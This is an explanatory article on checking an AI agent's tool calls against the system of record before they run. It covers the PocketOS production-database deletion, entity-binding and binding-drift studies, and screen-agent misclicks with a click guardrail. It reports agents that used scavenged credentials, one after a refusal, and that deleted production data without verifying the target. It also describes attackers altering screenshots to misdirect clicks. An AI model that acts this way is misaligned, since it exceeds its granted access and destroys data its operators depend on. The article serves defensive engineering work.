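# Checking an AI agent's account of what it is acting on before the action runs

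## What an agent claims about its target and what a harness can check

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly observing and acting through software. Companies use agents to write code, run database commands, change customers' orders and operate web pages. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, called the harness, gives it observations and carries out the actions described in that text. Each action affects an object, called the target, such as a record, file, server, button or pending request. Even with a sensible plan, an agent can do serious damage if it is wrong about which object it is changing or what condition that object is in. The harness may catch such a mistake because it receives every command before running it.

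### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One pass goes like this:

1. The harness gives the model an observation. At the start this is a prompt with instructions, a list of tools, a few facts such as the current folder, and the user's request.
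2. The model produces output, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool.
3. A request of the second kind is a tool call, a structured command with a tool name and arguments. In Bolin's example the tool runs shell commands, and the arguments are a command that prints a README file and the folder to run it in.
4. The harness reads the arguments and executes the operation.
5. The harness appends the result to the prompt as a new observation and queries the model again.

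The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool. That can take hundreds of calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. So when the model writes a command, it works from text that the harness supplied, some of it many steps old and some of it condensed. The model can't see the server or database directly, but the harness can check it between steps 3 and 4, when the command is complete and has not yet run.

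### Explicit and implied claims

Every tool call includes a target claim, which is what the model says or implies about which target it is acting on and what state that target is in. Some claims are explicit, as when an agent writes "this is the staging server" before restarting it. (Staging is the environment where a software team tests changes, and production is the one its customers use.) More often, the call's arguments imply the claim. A command to delete record 4417 implies that 4417 is the record the user meant and that it has not changed since the agent last read it.

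An agent can make a claim about its target even when its command has no arguments. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models routine tasks on nine database engines. On one engine, Valkey, production data sat in database 0, where every connection starts, and staging data in database 1. The models' instructions included this layout. In 23 of 432 trials, an agent assigned to clear staging emptied production instead, because it sent FLUSHDB, which empties the connection's current database, without first switching to database 1. The error was in the binding, the link from a name, description or screen position to one particular object. Here the connection determined the binding, and the command's text did not show it.

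Neither kind of claim is evidence. The model writes the sentence and the argument from the same context, so a mistake in the context will usually appear in both, and their agreement proves little. Making the agent spell out its claim is still useful because a program can then compare the claim with something else. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a coding harness whose shell tool refuses any command that lacks a declared type and reason. The harness runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records any mismatch between declaration and effect, so it can detect a mismatched deletion only after the files are gone.

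A check before execution needs a source other than the model: the system of record, which is the database or service whose data determine what is true of an object. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a harness component that treats each proposed call as untrusted data, takes a snapshot of the live backend, and uses the snapshot to work out facts such as who owns an order or whether a flight has left. A claim in the conversation that the customer has agreed does not affect the decision. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists a verifier that does not rely on the model's claims as a standard part of a harness.

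A failed check doesn't have to end the task. *Gamma* (2026) calls the agents in its robotics system "fluent proposers, not reliable reporters". A verifier in that system can admit, correct, reject or defer a claim. Deferring a claim means holding off on acting on it and asking or observing again.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

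The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database. The agent needed an API token, a string that authenticates requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed volume deletions. The agent deleted the volume with a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

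The request specified an operation and an ID but no environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and the delete operation acts on the volume. A reader cannot tell from such an ID whether it refers to staging or production. Given the task, the agent probably took the volume for a staging one, but the request does not show that.

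When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not verified the guess. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane presents it as ("the agent on the record"), because the model generated the text afterwards, from a context that included the deletion and a request to explain it. It could have produced much the same paragraph whatever had led to the call. Readers should also be cautious because the rule that the agent quotes and admits to breaking forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a tool for tracking versions of code), and the deletion was a web request to a hosting company.

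Crane at first believed that the loss was nearly total. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and his most recent usable copy was three months old. He restored from that copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Abdelwahab, reports that the company has since recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. The old API path that the agent used had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so people reading the dashboard were also misinformed about the backups.

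Press reports disagree on several points. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the deletion to Saturday, but Crane's post says Friday afternoon. Leib also reports that Railway's chief executive confirmed the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the recovery "apparently" full and reproduces Crane's message announcing it. On 4 May, Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, still wrote that the database was recovered from the three-month-old backup, but also included a statement from Railway that it had restored the data. Crane's and Railway's own statements are the better guide, and they indicate a weekend of real disruption and probably little or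 no permanent loss.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about how much access Railway tokens give. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives unrestricted access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up screens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave users a token with more access than they needed.

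Another Railway customer had already deleted production data by mistake with the same API operation on 13 April. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer had two volumes attached at the same place, tried to remove the spare, and removed the one with the production data instead. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS case.

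### Four questions to ask before the action runs

Suppose a harness had held the agent's request for a second and consulted Railway's data. It would have had four things to find out.

*Is this the object meant?* The answer was available from the same API. A customer's bug report, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows a query that returns each volume's instances and the service each instance is attached to. A harness that knew the task was confined to staging could have checked the query's result against that limit. Ordinary access controls do not make this comparison. Kaya and colleagues scripted a staging clean-up that ran against production on three database engines, and tried to stop it with a restricted account, a filter that rejects dangerous-looking commands, and both together. None of these stopped it on any engine, because the commands were ordinary changes that the account was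 allowed to make.

A harness can use the system of record to establish what an object is, but better lookups will not reveal the user's intention, which is not stored there. One task in the same study told agents to remove everything from production except five named tables. The list left out a backup copy of the orders, and agents deleted it. A harness comparing those deletions with the request would have found nothing wrong. That task accounts for 154 of the 392 trials that ended in permanent loss under default permissions.

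*Is the target still in the state the agent saw?* In a case that Kaya and colleagues summarise, an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command in February 2026 to tear down cloud infrastructure. It relied on an outdated file of what existed, and deleted the production database along with its automatic snapshots. This error resembles a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) bug, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it had not changed. PocketOS is a poor example of this problem, since no account suggests that the volume changed while the agent was working.

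*May this person's agent touch it?* Railway's server verified that the token was valid, but it could not check whether anyone had given the agent that token for this job. Security engineers call a related fault the "confused deputy", in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a party that lacks that authority. The PocketOS case only partly fits, because the company did own the database. Kaya and colleagues have reproduced the use of a scavenged credential. They planted an administrator's password in a table, and agents with restricted accounts found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused one of their requests.

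Nobody approved this exact action. Crane's first demand of the industry is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. The approval must also apply to the action that runs, so the system of Sankar and colleagues ties each confirmation to one action, its arguments and the state of the data, and accepts that confirmation only once.

In their tests, the guard stopped 1,702 calls by five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, that were handling simulated customer-service requests in retail, air travel and telecoms. Of these calls, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed, 268 concerned something the customer did not own, and 411 came out of order, mostly because the agent acted before it had identified the customer or read the record. A call can fall into more than one group. The models are small, and stronger ones may well produce a different mix.

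Where a check runs matters as much as what it tests. PocketOS's rules against destructive commands were text in the model's prompt, so the model could still write a command that broke them. The alternative is a reference monitor, a tamper-resistant component that every access must pass through and that is small enough to verify.

### What checking costs

Checks take time. A lookup by the harness adds a request to a server, and if the harness refuses the call, the model needs at least one more round trip to try something else. A safeguard can also be a deliberate delay, which users notice. An anonymous Railway customer reported in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that they could not reinstall a service because the volume they had deleted was still in its 48-hour grace period and counted against their storage limit.

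The larger drawback of a check is the false block, in which it stops a correct action. In the customer-service tests of Sankar and colleagues, agents without a guard completed 72.7% of tasks. With a guard that only reported that a call had not run, they completed 68.9%. When the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining gap could be chance. The unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of roughly 1,400 conversations. Whether preventing such changes justifies losing a few points of task success depends on how much harm they do, since a wrong refund does far less than a deleted database.

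Blunter rules reduce success on legitimate tasks far more. On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attacks, the same researchers let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required a change, success on those tasks did not fall.

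People also switch off checks they find tiresome. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes, in an anonymised example, three developers who disabled their agents' approval prompts because the prompts interrupted work. Two of the agents later dropped tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary, and a developer had just made them and meant to rebuild them, so a blanket ban on dropping production tables would have wrongly blocked both commands. But the set-up had no way to distinguish a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran.

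## Turning a name in the request into one specific record

Suppose a user tells an agent to "email Alex about the launch". The email tool needs an address, so the agent has to match "Alex" to one person in the company's directory, and it may also have to match "the launch" to one document or email thread. If the directory lists both Alex Chen and Alex Kumar, the agent can choose the right tool, fill in valid arguments and still email the wrong person.

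*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses the term "entity binding failure" for cases where the agent selects the correct tool but applies it to an entity other than the one the user meant. An entity is any person, document, event, account or ticket that a tool can act on. When a request mentions several entities, getting any one of them wrong counts as a failure, such as sending the right Alex the wrong launch document.

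These errors are easy to miss afterwards because the call succeeds. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise workflows, found that models often call the correct tool with the wrong parameters, and that the records they leave can look consistent even though they belong to the wrong object.

### The entity gate

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between the agent's choice of tool and the execution of the call. It works like this:

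1. The harness looks up which types of entity the tool requires. An email needs a person as its recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. For each mention in the request, the harness retrieves the plausible candidates. It should err towards too many, because the later steps cannot consider a candidate that this one has dropped.
3. It gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the mention.
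4. It accepts the best candidate only if that candidate's score, s₁, is above a minimum τ, and its lead over the runner-up, s₁ − s₂, is above a minimum δ.
5. If every required mention passes, the call runs. Otherwise the harness defers and asks the user a question that uses whatever separates the candidates, such as their teams.

The harness also records the evidence for each binding, so that someone can audit it later.

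The paper sets no values for τ and δ, so this example uses a minimum score (τ) of 0.70 and a minimum lead (δ) of 0.20. Alex Chen is on the launch team and scores 0.88, while Alex Kumar works in customer success and scores 0.41. Chen clears the minimum and leads by 0.47, so the email goes out. If Kumar has instead been writing to the user about the launch all week and scores 0.79, Chen's lead shrinks to 0.09, and the harness asks which Alex the user means. In a third case, neither has any link to the launch. Chen scores 0.52 because of an old email thread, and Kumar scores 0.21. The lead of 0.31 is wide enough, but 0.52 is below the minimum, so the harness also asks in this case.

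### How often agents chose the wrong entity

The test used 60 invented office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta attempted each task under six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four methods had no gate. In one, the agent acted directly on the request; in two, a filter first shortened the list of tools; and in the fourth, the agent received a list of retrieved candidates. The other two methods were the gate and a stricter version that also required recorded evidence for each binding.

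No agent chose a wrong tool in any run, but without a gate, agents acted on the wrong entity in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. The rate was 26.0% when agents acted directly, and retrieving candidates for them did not lower it.

The errors were concentrated in a few types of task. Agents acting directly were wrong in 100% of runs on calendar tasks that depended on time, where they typically moved an internal launch meeting instead of the launch event. They were also wrong in 100% of runs on truly ambiguous tasks, such as deleting "the old launch plan" when there were several. The error rate was 20% both where people or objects shared a name and where the same name appeared in several systems. It was 0% on tasks about document versions, similar customer accounts and near-duplicate records.

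The overall figure of 26% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The published percentages imply that the test had eight of the calendar tasks and five truly ambiguous ones. Agents acting directly took 78 wrong actions, 65 of them on those 13 tasks.

There are reasons to discount both groups. The ungated agents had to act without asking, and the scoring counted any action on a truly ambiguous task as wrong, so an error rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. On the calendar tasks, five models from three companies missed the intended event every time. The models may share a weakness, or the intended event may have been less obvious than the task writers believed. Suresh Babu and Indukuri say the rates describe constructed conditions and are not estimates of how common the errors are in deployment.

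### What the gate gave up

With the gate, wrong-entity actions fell from 78 to 0 in 300 runs, but correct actions also fell by 127, from 222 to 95. This lowered task success from 74.0% to 31.7%.

Some of those deferrals were right, since a truly ambiguous request needs a question. The paper also reports "safe success", which counts both correct completions and questions on truly ambiguous tasks. The gate's safe success rate was 40.0%, compared with 31.7% for correct completions alone. The difference, about 8%, is the share of runs on truly ambiguous tasks, or five tasks out of 60. The gate deferred on 68.3% of runs, so in 60% of all runs it withheld an action although the task had one correct answer on file.

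The paper nonetheless reports an over-clarification rate of 0% and concludes that the gate adds no needless friction to clear requests. That does not follow, because the paper counts a question as over-clarification only on tasks labelled "unambiguous", meaning that just one candidate plausibly matches. A task with two Alexes, one of whom is plainly the right one, is labelled "name collision", so a needless question there is left out of the rate. The same goes for document versions, accounts and near-duplicates. Even if the gate deferred on every calendar, name-collision, cross-system and truly ambiguous run, that would explain only 130 of its 205 deferrals. At least 75 must have come from types of task on which ungated agents made no mistakes, and most people would call those false blocks.

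However, the experiment is a weak guide to the drawbacks of a well-built gate. The tested version used structured prompts to have the model compare candidates, without a separately calibrated score, so the researchers had no real τ and δ to adjust. With a proper scoring model, a company could measure how many wrong actions and how many questions each setting produces, and could set a higher bar for deletions than for drafts. The paper ranks actions by risk, from reading to deleting, but its gate applies the same rule to all of them.

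### Newer models and hidden records

Current models make fewer of these errors when the right record exists. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, ran 24 models on 690 workplace tasks in a sandbox with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, a project board and website statistics. A program compared the final state of the databases with the correct one. Harmful side effects fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best models no longer updated the wrong calendar event, and the researchers saw only one case of sending to a wrong address, in which GPT-5.5 wrote to a placeholder address.

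The 1.9% covers every harmful change, including booking a meeting when the user's condition for it is not met, so it is not a wrong-record rate. It may also be lower than it would be on new tasks, because these tasks have been public since 2024 and could be in the models' training data. Weaker models still do badly. Mistral Small 4 caused side effects in 44.3% of tasks.

Many of the sandbox's search tools return at most five results. When five events came back, even the best models still sometimes assumed they had seen everything and stopped looking.

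Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of fault in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They asked agents to do things such as cancel a named passenger's flight reservation, and varied what the search returned when two reservations matched. The action was irreversible, so the right response was to ask. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents acted without asking, with a single-match case for comparison.

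| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, and only one exists | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One record and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One record and no sign of another | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |

The 36 earlier agents often acted on the record they were shown even when the search results indicated that there were two. Whenever the search count included a second record, the newest models opened it and never went on to act. When nothing indicated a second record, they behaved as if there were only one, which is reasonable given what they could see.

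Zhao and colleagues then measured how often agents change the wrong account in tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its retail lookup takes a name and a zip code and returns the first customer who matches. No two customers in the released data share both, so this flaw never affects the original tasks. The researchers added a namesake with the same zip code to 87 tasks. When the lookup returned the namesake first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23% of 1,131 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. When the lookup returned every match, neither model changed the wrong account in 40 conversations.

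These are the best wrong-record rates available for late-2026 models, but they apply only when two customers share a name and the lookup returns only one of them. That may be rare. In a survey of 418 lookup tools, 40% of the connectors and toolkits that cap their results did not indicate that more records existed, but nearly all of those return at least ten records, which is enough to show two customers with the same name. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned a single match for a key that several records can share, and three of those four were in benchmarks.

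### Why a gate cannot compensate for a bad lookup

The entity gate would not have prevented those wrong-account changes. If retrieval returns only one Alex, there is no runner-up, and that record passes with a high score.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take two situations with the same request, one with a single matching record and one with two, and suppose that nothing the agent is allowed to read differs between them. The agent's behaviour depends only on what it has read, so its probability of acting before it asks a question is the same in both. A check such as a prompt line, a gate or a second model changes how the agent responds to that text, but the text is still identical, so the probabilities stay equal. The check must therefore lower both by the same amount. It cannot stop the agent from acting on the wrong one of two records without stopping it equally often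 when there is only one. If the situations look slightly different, the two reductions can differ, but by no more than the total-variation distance between what the agent reads in each, without the check and with it, added together. (Total-variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

In the experiments, researchers added a line to the prompt telling agents to ask whenever more than one record might fit. When the lookup returned only the first match, this line lowered the rate at which agents acted on a single, correct record by more than 20 percentage points for 23 of the 36 earlier agents. But no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two.

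The proof allows only one solution, which is to read information the agent did not have before. A harness with its own access to the system of record could count the matching records and report the count, or refuse the call when there are two.

Showing the agent every match can also cause problems. With both accounts visible, Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 2 of 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 sol completed 9 of 40, compared with 17 of 20 and 15 of 20 when there was only one customer. They mostly failed because they asked for an email address that the simulated user did not have. The 13 earlier agents revealed some of the other customer's data in about 30% of conversations, even when the user could supply a street address to tell the accounts apart.

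*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies models that should ask a clarifying question only when the answer will change the result. Many of the questions in the retail tests did not meet that standard. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the account, and ten followed a reply that could not have been used to tell the two accounts apart.

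In the best design tested, when a lookup matched several customers, the server returned no account until the agent supplied a street address that fitted one of them. With this design, the 13 earlier agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer, and a truthful user who knew the street could not trigger a change to the wrong account. The researchers did not test users who lie about their street or have forgotten it. Anyone who knows a customer's address would also pass, so a company would still have to authenticate the user.

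### When the binding changes partway through a task

An agent often acts on the same record several times, and it may start with the right one but later switch to another. For example, a user might ask for the customer-facing "Weekly Sync", one of four meetings with that title, and then refer only to "that meeting". *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested eight models on 200 such workflows. The strongest model was Claude Opus 4.5. In 18% of the workflows that began with the right record, the agent later acted on a different one. In workflows with at least three actions, the rate of choosing the wrong record was 3% for the first two actions and 28% for the third.

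Having the harness store the first binding and make every later step use it, called a lock, eliminated the drift. But a lock also preserves a first binding that is wrong. To measure the harm, the researchers planted a wrong binding at the start. Across 1,280 workflow runs, agents without a lock took 907 wrong actions and agents with one took 2,746. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number rose from 52 to 442. One planted error could also spread to other entities. If the agent started from the wrong company account, its final step emailed that account's owner.

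The direction of this result is unsurprising, since the lock worked as designed and the prompt also told agents not to switch entities. Because the error was planted, the result doesn't show how often agents get the first binding wrong by themselves. Still, the size of the increase is a good reason to run the entity gate before setting the lock. The alternative is to work out the target again from the original request before each action. When a small second model did this, wrong actions fell to 189, but unnecessary questions rose from 743 to 2,056.

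### The right evidence and the wrong identifier

An agent can also find the right record and then put a different identifier in the call. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6, running in Codex, had to submit a filtered bibliography for a literature review. It had read everything the task required, including a record that gave the bibliography's identifier as cites_filtered_v3, but it submitted cset_filtered_61. It correctly copied the review's own identifier, which ended in 61, so it may have blended the two, though the log cannot confirm this. The simulator did not execute the action.

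The case comes from a benchmark of 656 tasks in six fields, including customer service, healthcare and finance. The researchers ran five models, each in two harnesses, three times on every task. A program recorded which facts each agent had established about which entity before it acted. Reading the amount of one charge did not count as evidence for refunding another, even if the amounts were equal.

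The benchmark has no separate rate for wrong identifiers, but its results limit how high that rate could be for tasks with a single action. When agents had gathered all the required evidence before acting, they succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a generic harness, at 83%. Wrong identifiers can account for at most the remaining cases, which also include other mistakes.

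Acting too early was far more common. Agents acted before finishing the required reading in 37% to 67% of the single-action runs in which they acted. When the researchers made a decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks, three of the combinations still acted about half the time. The models could usually recognise a justified action, though. In a comparison on 100 tasks, agents given all the evidence and a ready-made action judged it correctly 95% to 99% of the time. They completed only 28% to 52% of the same tasks when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves.

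A harness can catch an error like the bibliography one by comparing two strings, because the correct identifier was already in a record the agent had read. Lin and colleagues tested a larger package that included such a comparison. It required agents to base their queries on open questions, cite evidence for the proposed action, and pass a check of the action's format and any identifiers fixed by the task data. On single-action tasks, success for GPT-5.6 in Codex rose from 52.7% to 74.0%. On tasks with several interdependent actions, it fell from 64.4% to 32.6%, and more runs failed to finish. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code showed the same pattern, while Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code improved on both kinds of task. Because the package changed several things at once, these results can't be attributed to the identifier check alone.

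## Clicking the wrong thing on a screen

Some agents use a computer through its screen, much as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as click(450, 320), and the harness clicks 450 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 320 from the top. These agents can operate software that they have no other way to connect to, but their calls contain no record identifier that a harness could look up.

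Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that a click's coordinates have no meaning without the screenshot. Clicking the same coordinates may open a help page in one window and confirm a payment in another. A harness can refuse any call to a tool named delete_volume, or any call whose argument is a production ID. Such rules do not work for clicks, because harmful and harmless clicks have the same tool name and the same sort of arguments.

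### How accurately models click

A grounding error occurs when a model targets a screen element, such as a button, link or field, but selects the wrong location for it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of why screen agents fail, counts a failure as a grounding error only if the model's reasoning identifies the correct target and the action then misses it or fails to activate it. An agent's failure to find an export menu, for example, would not count as a grounding error.

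Benchmarks test this step separately from the rest of the task. The best-known one, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screens, wrote the instructions and drew a box around each target. The model receives the instruction and the screenshot and returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box. The targets take up 0.07% of the screenshot on average, which on a 4K display is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide.

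When the benchmark came out in early 2025, the best model hit 18.9% of the targets, and a search procedure in which GPT-4o suggested where to look raised this to 48.1%. Scores have since risen much higher. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the screenshot in stages, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GroundingPI* (2026) gives Astra 97.88% on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier set, and 86.70% on OSWorld-G, which also tests layout reasoning and precise manipulation.

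Models do worse when the target is smaller than a button. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,500 screenshots, split equally among spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the strongest models got right.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 97.6 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
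| Text documents | 69.6 | 63.2 | 53.4 |
| Professional applications | 82.4 | 81.2 | 82.0 |

About a quarter of the text tasks asked for a tight box around a passage, which is harder than a click and which an agent seldom needs. But none of the leading models got more than half of the placements right even when they only had to place a text cursor immediately before, after or between words. In the professional applications, icons made up 38% of the targets and 57.3% of the failures. Some of the icon failures were probably not grounding errors in the strict sense, since a model that doesn't know what an icon means will click the wrong one however well it aims. Both kinds of error look the same in a benchmark that records only the final point.

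Some errors in the same tests came from mismatched coordinate scales and had little to do with vision. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% because it mostly gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although the prompt asked for pixels on a 1,024 by 768 screen. On the model's scale, (500, 500) is the centre of the screen, but a harness that reads it as pixels will click 116 pixels too low. After Sacco and colleagues converted the coordinates, the model scored 78.1%. A harness can prevent this error by using the right scale for each model.

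Broader tests also suggest that vision remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

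Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already failed, and none of them involved clicking, so the 73% applies only to their mix of questions and doesn't show how often agents misclick. Their finding about extra reasoning is more useful here because it suggests that telling an agent to think longer before it clicks won't help much when it has misread the screen.

Instructions that depend on spatial relations may be harder still. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, hit 32.4% of the targets, while people chose the right one 96.9% of the time. The people and the models followed slightly different procedures, and newer models have since appeared, so the gap may now be smaller.

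### Where the wrong clicks land

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConClick* that most wrong clicks hit another element rather than empty background, where a click usually does nothing and the agent can try again. They ran ten open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of screenshots, and about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element. Random clicks would have done so only 23% to 39% of the time. In one of their examples, an agent that should open an invoice's details clicks "Pay now" instead of "Review details".

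Different models also tended to make the same mistake. In 55% to 79% of the cases that at least two models got wrong, several models chose the same wrong element. A second model given the same screenshot may therefore agree with the first one's error. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, so frontier models may behave differently.

But some clicks that benchmarks reject are harmless. A shop's page often links a product's picture and name to the same place, but the benchmark's target box surrounds only one of them. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) performed the models' clicks in a real browser and compared the outcome with that of clicking the intended target. They blocked any request that would have changed the server's data. About one in five rejected clicks on a code-hosting site, and one in three on a shopping site, had the intended outcome.

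This correction matters mainly for web pages. Human reviewers judged 14.4% of the rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-V2's web screenshots to be equivalent to the right click, compared with about 1% on its desktop and mobile screenshots. ScreenSpot-Pro consists largely of desktop software, so most of its recorded misses are probably real.

### The claim that 56.7% of actions miss

Liu and colleagues give a far higher error rate. They write that 56.7% of computer-use actions across 369 tasks miss their intended target, and cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). But that benchmark does not measure misclicks. It reports the share of tasks that agents completed, the share they completed while choosing correctly whether to use a software tool, and the average number of steps.

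The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of tasks when it had up to 50 steps, so the 56.7% figure is almost certainly the share of tasks it failed. A system in the same study that combined two models failed less often, completing 49.5% of tasks.

Task failures and misclicks are different. An agent can click the right thing every time and still fail because it planned badly or ran out of steps. It can also miss a button, notice that nothing happened, click again and finish the task. Many actions in these runs were not clicks, since agents could also call tools that edited a spreadsheet or changed a setting directly.

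The two rates can be far apart. Claude 4 Sonnet took about 20 steps per task. If each step had an independent 56.7% chance of missing, the chance of 20 hits in a row would be 0.433²⁰, or about 1 in 19 million. An agent can recover from some misses, but at that rate it would be very unlikely to have completed 43% of its tasks. If instead a single miss always ruined a task and nothing else did, a miss rate of only about 4% per step would produce the observed failures. Neither calculation estimates the true rate, which can't be determined from the study's data.

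The failure rate is also out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for a revised version of the underlying benchmark, shows Claude Fable 5 completing 86.0% of tasks in August 2026.

The mistake affects part of Liu and colleagues' argument. They say that clicks misdirected by an attacker would be indistinguishable from routine errors, because agents already miss more than half the time. If routine misses are much rarer than that, a run of misdirected clicks should be easier to notice.

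### A guardrail that looks at the click

Liu and colleagues describe a real failure, however often it occurs. They call it a "visual confused deputy", in which the model intends to click one element but gives coordinates that belong to another on the real display. This can happen because of a grounding error, because someone altered the screenshot before the model received it, or because the screen changed after the screenshot. The name fits the altered screenshot best, since in an ordinary grounding error nobody is using the agent's authority for their own ends.

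A model that has misread the screen will probably misread it again when asked to check its own click. *The Perception Gap*, a survey of defences for these agents, calls the layer that reads the screen the least defended component in existing surveys. Liu and colleagues therefore put their check outside the agent. It has two channels, one for the image and one for the text:

1. The guardrail intercepts the click and receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the model's stated reason.
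2. It cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the point. A small model converts the square into a list of numbers that represents its appearance, and the guardrail finds the closest match among stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons.
3. It does the same with the stated reason, using stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. "Save the current document to disk" is one of the safe ones.
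4. If either channel's closest match is on the dangerous side, it blocks the click.

This takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre chip, which is little compared with the time the agent's own model needs.

The largest test of whether the guardrail catches misclicks used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro. For each one, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, for 1,040 cases. In the variant that worked best, the image channel decided whether to allow a click, and the text channel could only block clicks that the image channel had allowed. This variant stopped 87.4% of the wrong clicks (its recall), or about 682 of 780. It let through 88.8% of the correct ones (its specificity), stopping about 29 of 260 by mistake.

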